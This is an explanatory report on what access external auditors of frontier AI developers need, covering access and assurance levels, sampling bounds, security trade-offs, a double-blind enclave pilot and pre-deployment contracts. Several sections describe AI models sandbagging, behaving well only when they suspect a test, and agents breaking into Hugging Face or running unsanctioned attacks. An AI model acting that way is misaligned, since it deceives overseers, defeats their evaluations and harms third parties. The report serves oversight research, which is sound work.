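# Access for external auditors of AI developers, before and during deployment

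## Who audits AI developers, and what access means

In an external audit, a person or organisation outside an AI developer checks its models, practices or safety claims. The developers discussed here train the most capable general-purpose models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They test their own models and publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68 per cent were the developers' own. There are no common rules on what an external auditor may see. The developer and auditor usually agree on this in a contract, which they rarely publish.

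Take one audit question: does a model behave as its developer says? Suppose the developer claims that its chatbot gives conservative and liberal users the same answers. The claim rules out a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to the person using it. An auditor who can only chat with the model can ask the same questions under both political identities and compare the replies. If a hundred pairs match, the auditor still knows little about the next pair. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use sycophancy as their own example and describe a stronger test. It needs the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. The auditor trains a classifier, a small separate program, to guess from those numbers whether the user came across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier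 can tell, the model probably has nothing on which to base a slanted answer, and that is evidence about conversations nobody has tried. (A classifier that succeeds proves less, because a model may register a user's politics without acting on them.)

### The four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for everything that surrounds the model. The table applies each term to the sycophancy claim.

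| Kind of access | What the auditor can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | The auditor asks about taxes once as a conservative and once as a liberal, and compares the answers. |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus limited internals, such as output probabilities or some activations | The auditor reads how probable "yes" was in each case, which can reveal a lean too slight to change the printed answer. |
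| White-box | The full weights (the numbers a model learns in training), activations and architecture | The auditor trains classifiers on activations from every layer of the network. |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents and staff | The auditor checks whether the people who rated answers during training gave high marks to flattery. |

Papers draw the lines between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples) as white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists it under outside-the-box access, along with "helpful-only" models, which are versions without the usual refusals. The same paper puts the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, under grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For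 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the chain of thought as something that black-box access sometimes includes. A contract for "grey-box access" may therefore cover quite different things, so an auditor does better to list the specific items.

### Why questioning the model is not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit. When they wrote, every voluntary external audit of a leading closed model that they knew of had given auditors only black-box access and, at most, limited documentation. They point out that no one can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a response. When a product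 refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter in front of it blocked the request. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain an answer helps little, because the explanation often does not match how the model reached it.

With white-box access, the auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for failures much faster than by trial and error. Fine-tuning tests for dormant abilities. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training almost entirely, so an ability that safety training only hid will often come back. Outside-the-box access lets the auditor see the developer's own records, including which shortcuts the company took, what its internal tests found,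 and whether it acted on the findings.

Part of this argument holds for any technology, because a finite set of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. The benefit of reading a model's internals is less certain. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, accepted in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to check whether an application has discriminated unlawfully. The problem of leaked test questions can also be addressed without giving auditors access to the model's internals. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)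 describes a pilot between Google and AVERI, an auditing institute founded in January 2026, in which Google cannot see the auditor's prompts.

Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most auditors still had the same access as an ordinary user, and that only a few pilots gave them more. By November, OpenAI was promising more access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors would receive saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its engineers, "based on what each evaluation needs".

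### Who the auditors are and who pays them

The four organisations in that OpenAI agreement are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and they already show how mixed the field is.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Donations from foundations and individuals fund it, along with a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they let it use their models extensively for free. METR has disclosed that this free access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

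Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It began under a nonprofit sponsor, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and had raised money from investors (Apollo Research, 2026). The parties it works for generally pay it, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls for fair market value and rules out any fee that depends on the outcome. Apollo is also building monitoring products and wants companies at the frontier of AI agents among its first customers, so it could end up selling to companies it audits.

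Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for overseeing AI systems. Its donation appeal, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, lists developers and governments among the users of those tools.

Commercial firms have become involved more recently. Goodfire makes software for interpreting models' internals. Its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it seems more like a consultant than an auditor. Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either company's press release.

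Taxpayers fund the national AI institutes. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has substantially less. Both have tested models before release. Regulators mostly rely on results produced by others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes them as reading leaderboards, technical reports and audits, and as able in some places to order an evaluation or a disclosure.

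The developer usually decides which auditors get access, regardless of who pays them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR is funded by donations, so it does not need developers' fees, but it still needs a developer's permission to access the next model. Legislation will not necessarily change this. An Illinois law will require large developers to undergo independent audits from 2028, but the developers will commission the auditors themselves.

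Financial auditing gives a reason to worry about companies paying their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that before Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They list other ways to fund audits, including payments from insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator, but recommend none because there is so little evidence on how well these work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that auditors have no other significant commercial business with the company and no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture's position at Anthropic appears not to meet the first condition.

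### When auditors seek access

Before release, while the developer can still change the model or delay its release, the auditor wants to know what the finished model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Auditors usually have little time. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model.

Training and internal deployment come before public release. A company may use a model on its own code and research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and harm can arise in either case. An auditor at this stage needs checkpoints, logs and staff to talk to, which is the reason for embedding evaluators in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools in October.

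After public release, anyone with an account can test the product. Charnock and colleagues point out that this is a poor substitute for dedicated auditor access because the safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. Developers also keep changing their systems, so a correct finding may no longer hold a month later.

After an incident, auditors instead need to find out what happened and why, and the evidence is in the company's records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose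 judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

### Denial of entry and interference

Access can fail through denial of entry or interference. Denial of entry is any act or rule that stops an audit from starting, or that keeps a needed model or record out of its scope. Interference is any act or rule that limits what auditors can see, conclude or publish once they have begun. Neither term implies bad faith. For example, a rule that protects patients' medical records counts as denial of entry if it keeps something auditors need out of the audit.

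OpenAI's November programme both denies assessors entry to one kind of record and interferes with some of their work. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. The interference affects Apollo's assessors, who may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to further staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

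If an audit never starts, there is no report, and the public may not learn that anyone asked for an audit. If the developer interferes with an audit, the report can still look complete unless the auditor is free to describe the limits on its work. Anthropic's terms with METR address this by giving Anthropic no veto over publication and allowing it to require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

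### Why developers limit access

The most serious worry is theft of a model's weights, because whoever copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Trade secrets can leak even without access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities alone can let an outsider work out details of a model's size and architecture, and that an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Sharing customer logs raises a separate problem, because the people in them never agreed to an audit. Access could also help people cause harm. A helpful-only model would assist a malicious auditor with a cyberattack, and a full account of how a safety filter fails would help anyone trying to bypass it. Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

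Casper and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that other industries manage it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run white-box tests through an interface, or have them work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Auditors can sign confidentiality contracts, as staff do, and staff may well be the greater risk because rival companies keep recruiting them. This answer is incomplete because, as Casper and colleagues also say, nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a full audit. They suspect that developers also resist deeper audits because these may expose weak performance or careless risk management and create legal liability.

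These reasons do not explain every limit on access. Fear of theft justifies keeping weights on the premises, but it does not explain why a test lasts only four days. Release schedules are a more likely cause, along with the staff time an audit takes, which Charnock and colleagues also list as a burden.

### The three roles of the state

A government can itself audit developers, as Britain does through AISI and the United States does through CAISI. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

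A state can also control who else audits developers by accrediting or barring auditors and punishing negligent ones. Chinese law requires a security assessment before certain data leaves the country, and US export controls can block foreign access to AI technology, so either state can stop a foreign audit even if the developer wants it.

A government's third role, which gets less attention, is as a possible subject of an audit, because it may train models or use them in its own work. Brundage and colleagues mention governments as developers only in a footnote. They generally prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep experts, and partly so that no single institution holds all the power over AI oversight. The concern about concentrated power is stronger when the state is the developer, because a national institute would be auditing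 its own government, and that government would decide whether anyone else could audit it.

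## Deciding how much access a safety claim needs

An auditor can find out whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it. To find out whether the company's training rewarded the chatbot for deceiving people, the auditor needs to see the training records. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that different questions in safety testing need different levels of access.

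Two papers from January 2026 propose scales with similar abbreviations. Charnock and colleagues use AL levels to grade the access a developer gives the auditor, while Brundage and colleagues use AAL levels to grade how much confidence the finished audit can support, so AL2 and AAL-2 are not equivalent.

### Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three aspects: what the auditor can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the auditor has. They split the disclosures into training data, the deployment set-up, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. They combine these into three Access Levels, designed for testing dangerous capabilities such as helping with a cyberattack. Each level includes everything in the one below.

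| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; a helpful-only version; the chain of thought; the power to switch safety filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data; control over sampling; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines; the filters themselves |
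| Training data | Topics and sources left out; dual-use topics included; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Deployment set-up | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Running settings; configuration of connected tools and data | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
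| Developer's own tests | Statements about what they found, including conflicting results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them; design and performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

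(Log-probabilities show how likely each possible next word was, and logits are the raw scores behind them. Dual-use topics have both peaceful and harmful applications, as virology does.)

AL1 includes more than its label suggests. The paper's summary describes it as black-box access with "minimal information", but auditors also get the design and measured performance of the safety filters, which is substantial information on the paper's own scale of disclosure. Charnock and colleagues put these details at the lowest level because they think the EU's code of practice already requires them. An auditor who agrees to "AL1" based on the label could therefore ask for too little. The 20 business days are also generous by current standards. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had one week.

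The paper suggests AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a model with a significant jump in capabilities, and AL3 for a step-change or a release decision that depends on the results. This is sensible but slightly circular, because only the developer's own tests can show how big the jump is before the auditor arrives. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities will therefore also offer too little access.

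More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities help an auditor who is short of time because they give a precise result from fewer runs. But an auditor with one week can't read hundreds of pages of documentation, and even the complete training data may not reveal a backdoor that white-box tools would find.

The evidence that external auditors find more with deeper access comes mainly from other researchers' experiments. In several of these, researchers manipulated the internals of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and found harmful behaviour that prompts had missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The case for AL3 is therefore an extrapolation from open models to closed ones, though the two are similar enough to make it plausible.

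### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can still mislead. An auditor may correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled while staff use an internal version with much wider permissions. The company may connect a new tool to the chatbot a week after the test, or protect its public service well but leave the weights on a poorly guarded server. They call it an "abstraction error" to mistake one part of the company for the whole. Audits at higher AI Assurance Levels rule out more of these errors, and the top two levels also address deliberate deception.

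| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; chain of thought and logits; switchable filters; written statements from the company; some interviews | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | The company did what it said in the areas the auditor sampled, and the audited model is the one in use |
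| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data and detailed logs; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | There was no large hidden training run, and most concealment would have come to light |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | The claim holds even if the company is trying to cheat |

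The cost figures are loose estimates. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so the audit can catch mistakes but not concealment. An AAL-2 auditor reproduces some of the company's own tests and checks whether managers followed the release procedure, but has to assume that the sampled areas are typical. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who thinks the company would exploit any opportunity to deceive. Brundage and colleagues modelled AAL-4 on how arms control treaties are verified, and they suggest that a US-China agreement on AI safety might need it.

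In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to follow by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting trade secrets and the field agreed on methods. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both depended on large investments soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

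An auditor who gets every item in AL3 for one model, and six weeks to use them, can learn a great deal about that model. If the developer has a second model that it never mentioned, the auditor learns nothing about it, and confidence in the company as a whole may be no higher than AAL-1. Auditors can also fail to use the access they have. For example, an auditor who has full access to the weights but only runs a standard questionnaire has done a black-box test. A contract should therefore state separately what the auditor will receive and what conclusion the audit is supposed to support.

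### What repeated testing can establish

At the lower levels, much of an audit consists of running the model many times and counting failures. If the model misbehaves with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. After a clean result, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. For small p this is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

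At 95 per cent confidence, 300 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, and 30,000 rule out rates above about 0.01 per cent. If a model does something in 1 per cent of runs, an auditor who does only 50 runs will miss it about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

Whether 0.01 per cent is good enough depends on how much people use the model. At that rate, a product that handles ten million conversations a day could still fail in a thousand of them. The time needed for the runs also depends on the task. An auditor can easily collect 30,000 one-line answers, but 30,000 hour-long agent tasks would take almost three and a half years if run one after another. Auditors have to run many copies of the model at once, so a developer's query limit partly determines which failure rates an audit can rule out.

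Log-probabilities, which come with AL2, save some of this work. If the auditor wants to know how often a model answers "yes" to a particular prompt, one query can give the probability, even if it is 0.01 per cent. The saving is smaller for long tasks, because a failure can happen in too many ways for the auditor to add up all their probabilities.

#### When the test inputs are unrepresentative

The 3/n bound applies only to the kind of input that the auditor sampled. An auditor can conclude little about the model's behavior in Polish from 300 clean runs in English. Running ten prompts thirty times each is also weaker evidence than running 300 different prompts, because all ten may miss a topic where the model fails.

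To make a test resemble ordinary use, the auditor needs the system prompt, the connected tools and ideally a sample of real conversations with personal details removed. AL1 covers the prompt and the tools. None of the three Access Levels includes real conversations, so an auditor who wants them has to negotiate for them separately.

Attackers are a harder case because they look for an input that works and then reuse it. A strange string of characters that defeats the safeguards will almost never turn up in a random sample, but it may work every time for someone who knows it, so the auditor has to search as an attacker would. With AL2, the filters' responses can help show which attempts came close, and with AL3, gradients indicate what to change next.

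#### When the model behaves differently in tests

If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, more runs don't help. After 30,000 runs without a failure, the auditor may still know very little about how the model behaves outside tests.

One version of this problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In experiments described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, prompting did not reliably restore the full performance of models built to sandbag, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. This is a good reason to ask for fine-tuning, and hence for AL2. However, fine-tuning does not reliably detect sandbagging, because the same training sometimes also improved models that had not been holding back.

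Fine-tuning of this kind brings out a hidden ability but is less effective at exposing a model that is honest only when tested. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of being evaluated. An auditor can compare test results with logs of real use, which requires outside-the-box access. With AL3, the auditor can also look for activations that track whether an input looks like a test, alter them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

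### Which claims need which level

Neither paper assigns specific claims to levels, so the table matches them roughly, based on what each level includes. It gives the lowest level at which an auditor can seriously test each claim.

| Claim | Access Level | Assurance Level | Why a lower level falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | AL2 | AAL-2 | Queries can prove that a model can do X. Arguing that it can't requires fine-tuning and a check for sandbagging. |
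| Safeguards stop X | AL1 for known attacks, AL2 for skilled attackers | AAL-1 for known attacks, AAL-2 for skilled attackers | The auditor must switch filters off to see which layer stops a request, and skilled attacks take deeper access and more time. |
| Training did not reward X | AL3, plus records of rewards | AAL-3 | A sample can disprove the claim, but confirming it requires the full training record. |
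| The company follows its own policy | None is sufficient | AAL-2 | The evidence is in decision records and interviews, not in the model. |

A developer can often help an auditor by making a narrower claim. "Our tests found no sign that the model can do X" needs only AL1, and an auditor can check it in a few weeks. "The model cannot do X" sounds similar but is much harder to support.

The Access Levels suit the claim about training poorly. AL2 adds nothing to AL1 on training data. AL3 adds a breakdown of the datasets but does not mention the reward signals, the scores that reinforce some outputs over others. Apollo Research's proposal for outside assessments of training runs, which MINT Research summarises, suits the claim better and has three tiers of access. In the first, assessors test intermediate checkpoints. The second gives them the training data, practice environments, reward models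 and rollouts (records of the model's attempts during training). The third covers how the developer responded to warning signs. An auditor needs the second tier to check what training rewarded, because a checkpoint test shows only how the model behaves on the auditor's own tasks.

The sampling bound also applies to these records. If an auditor draws 3,000 training episodes at random and none of them rewarded X, the true share is probably below 0.1 per cent. In a run of a million episodes, up to a thousand could still have rewarded X. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a company that chose the episodes could leave out the embarrassing ones.

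Auditors may be able to do some of this without receiving the data. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, showed how outside evaluators could query a non-public training dataset without seeing sensitive material. Such queries could reveal whether X appears in the data, but would not by themselves show whether training rewarded it.

### What deeper access costs in security

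A developer deciding on these requests also has to consider what could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out an Access–Risk Matrix for this purpose in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI developers and auditing organisations.

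Each row of the matrix is a type of access, such as reading a model's internals, and each column is a risk, such as theft. Each cell describes what could happen and usually gives a rating. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly. A separate table pairs each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns responsibility to the developer alone or to both parties. Together, the matrix and the table show which controls apply to each type of access.

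| Type of access | Risks rated high | Main controls for those risks |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Bypassing of safeguards | Time-limited testing; agreed procedures for disclosing flaws |
| Reading weights and activations | Model theft; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; systems that block export; session logs; staff screening; destruction of data afterwards |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Manipulation; bypassing of safeguards; use of the model as a weapon; access that outlasts the audit | Sandboxed fine-tuning; vetting of auditors; credentials that expire automatically |
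| System prompts and settings | None | Not applicable |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns; tools against data loss |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; security training; duty to report incidents |
| Connected tools and software | Access that outlasts the audit | Automatic expiry; a checklist for ending access |
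| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the audit | Multifactor authentication; hardware keys; the fewest permissions possible |

Every type of access carries some risk. Outsiders can use even ordinary queries to train a copy of a model on its answers. Hurel and colleagues consider write access the most dangerous because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor that affects every later user, but their table of controls has no entry for manipulating the model. A simple precaution would be to let the auditor change only a copy of the model, which the developer deletes after the audit.

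That precaution also helps with an apparent disagreement. Charnock and colleagues think AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to create significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues class fine-tuning as write access, which the matrix rates as high risk. But the same row covers direct access to the production weights or safety controls, for which the high rating is much more justified. An auditor who fine-tunes a copy through a controlled interface never holds the weights and cannot affect other users. Developers have sold a similar service to customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

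The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Few of their real-world examples involve an auditor. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending weights to outsiders, but a much weaker one against AL3, because auditors can use white-box tools without taking the weights off the developer's premises.

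The matrix does not estimate how much an audit would gain from each type of access, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether a risk is worth taking. To test whether a model really lacks an ability, an auditor needs to fine-tune it, and using a disposable copy removes much of the danger. To confirm a claim about training, an auditor needs training data and methods, which are far more sensitive because they could help a competitor build a similar model. To check whether a company follows its own policy, an auditor mostly needs decision records and interviews. The matrix has no row for either, so a developer that refuses them on security grounds needs a justification other than the matrix.

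### The double-blind pilot

In an ordinary outside test, the auditor's prompts go to the developer's servers, so the questions can leak. Giving the auditor the model's weights would avoid this, but the weights could be stolen. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot designed to protect both the questions and the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists four partners: AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and OpenMined.

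OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. AVERI ran the first with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore institute then ran the second with its own prompts.

Both evaluations used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. Google and the evaluator first approved the code that would run there, and the hardware produced evidence that the enclave had loaded only that code. The encrypted weights and prompts then went into the enclave. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the approvals and the run. In the first evaluation, only AVERI could decrypt the answers. It graded them and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research, but the partners published no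 safety score.

The hardest part was approving code that neither side wanted to show in full. A developer's code for running a model contains trade secrets, but unseen code might send the evaluator's prompts back to the developer. The partners let each side hide sections of its code as long as those sections used only functions from an approved list, none of which could reach the network. An evaluator can then accept code without reading all of it.

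Google DeepMind and OpenMined did not give a run time when they announced the pilot. In a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI, the secure computation took just over a minute, but that test used GPT-2, a small, long-outdated model, and five rows of a public dataset. For the 2026 pilot, MINT Research reports a computing overhead below 5 per cent, a figure the partners took from measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review took more resources than the computing.

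The pilot did not fully achieve its design. Some of Google's proprietary code remained outside the approved-list system, which Google disclosed and AVERI accepted. Google's services also sign and verify the evidence about what the enclave is running, so the evaluator still has to trust Google to some extent. The model in the pilot fitted on a single chip, but larger models need clusters of chips, which the partners named as their next step.

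The pilot also gave AVERI no deeper access than an ordinary interface would have. AVERI saw the model's answers and could keep its questions secret. Secrecy prevents a developer from training on the questions, but a model could still recognise a test. Secrecy also provides no evidence about training or company policy.

A one-off test also can't show that customers are still using the same model months later. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes using similar hardware to let users verify that the model they are using passed its audit, and the team has built a prototype. For company policy, the forum post *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests putting an open-source language model inside an enclave, where it could repeatedly check a developer's internal practice for an external auditor. Such a system would depend on the language model's judgement,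 and judgement was the weak point of the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

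## Getting in before a model is released

In a pre-deployment audit, outsiders test a model while its developer is preparing it for release. OpenAI has published parts of its contracts with auditors, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has described how its members work with them.

### From invitation to publication

A developer first chooses an auditor based on what it wants an outsider to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three purposes: to confirm the developer's tests, to examine the same safety claims with different methods, and to supply expertise the company lacks. An auditor who repeats the developer's tests needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. One who attacks the safeguards needs them set up as they will be for users. Someone hired only for expertise may never judge a safety claim,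 so a developer can truthfully announce that outsiders took part even if none checked its conclusions.

Sometimes the developer wants a review of its methods instead of new tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that the company fine-tuned to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI thought few outside organisations could repeat such large experiments, so over several weeks it showed reviewers its methods and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons when it rejected a suggestion. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but reviewers who run no tests themselves can miss mistakes in how the developer carried out its tests, as the Frontier Model Forum also points out.

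Next, the two sides agree on the scope, and above all on which claim the audit will test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. The claim determines which harness the auditor needs, meaning the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. An auditor measuring a model's best performance should use the strongest harness that a capable user would have, while one comparing models should use the same harness for all of them. Results also depend on the budget for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When AISI raised the limit on a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still improving at the highest budget. A developer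 that limits the auditor's budget may therefore cause the auditor to underestimate what the model can do.

Under the contract extracts that OpenAI released, an auditor may use its results for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing them. Confidential information includes a non-public model's outputs, the auditor's work based on them, and the terms of the contract. A non-public model is any version that OpenAI has not released by the time of publication. On a plain reading, results from a helpful-only version or an early checkpoint stay confidential even after the launch, because OpenAI never releases those versions. These may be the most informative results, so an auditor should try to negotiate an exception before signing.

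The Frontier Model Forum expects auditors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. It also wants developers to share only "the minimum information necessary". An auditor can hardly judge what is necessary without knowing what exists, so it helps to ask for a list of the developer's own tests at this stage. For cyber tests, the auditor and developer also need to agree beforehand whether the model can reach the internet, who monitors it and who can stop a run.

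The developer then gives the auditor access to the model, usually through an interface to its own servers. The auditor should record the exact version, because the developer may keep training the model during the audit. For GPT-5, OpenAI provided early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety. This arrangement is good because OpenAI had time to fix problems in the early versions, and the later ones were close to what users received.

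During testing, the auditor has to check that scores are not distorted. OpenAI lists refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks, cheating and sandbagging as possible causes. In a test for sandbagging, Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause it to lose some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. Apollo needed access to the model's reasoning to find this reason for doubt.

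The developer reviews the auditor's draft before publication. METR (2026) had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its report on GPT-5.6 Sol for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had also required approval of METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

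An audit can influence a release only if the developer gets the results before it decides. Patricia Paskov of AVERI described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the decision. The public report may come later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was published on 3 September, and AISI published its finding that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations 25 days later, on 28 September. OpenAI may have known the result earlier.

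### What to ask for

An auditor has the most bargaining power before signing, so the contract should list each of these items separately.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The final version or a close checkpoint | Later training can add abilities or change behaviour, so findings about an early version may not hold for the product. |
| A version without safeguards | A refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. The auditor also needs the guarded version if the audit covers safeguards. |
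| Raw chain of thought | It can show that the model suspected a test or planned to cheat. A summary may leave this out. |
| Fine-tuning | It can bring out abilities that safety training or sandbagging hides. |
| Adequate rate limits | They determine how many runs fit into the available time, and so how rare a failure the auditor can detect. |
| The developer's own results | The auditor can recheck surprising results and those close to a danger threshold. |
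| Enough days | Long agent tasks take time to run, and someone then has to read the transcripts. |
| No storage of the auditor's prompts | A developer that keeps the questions could train the next model on them. |

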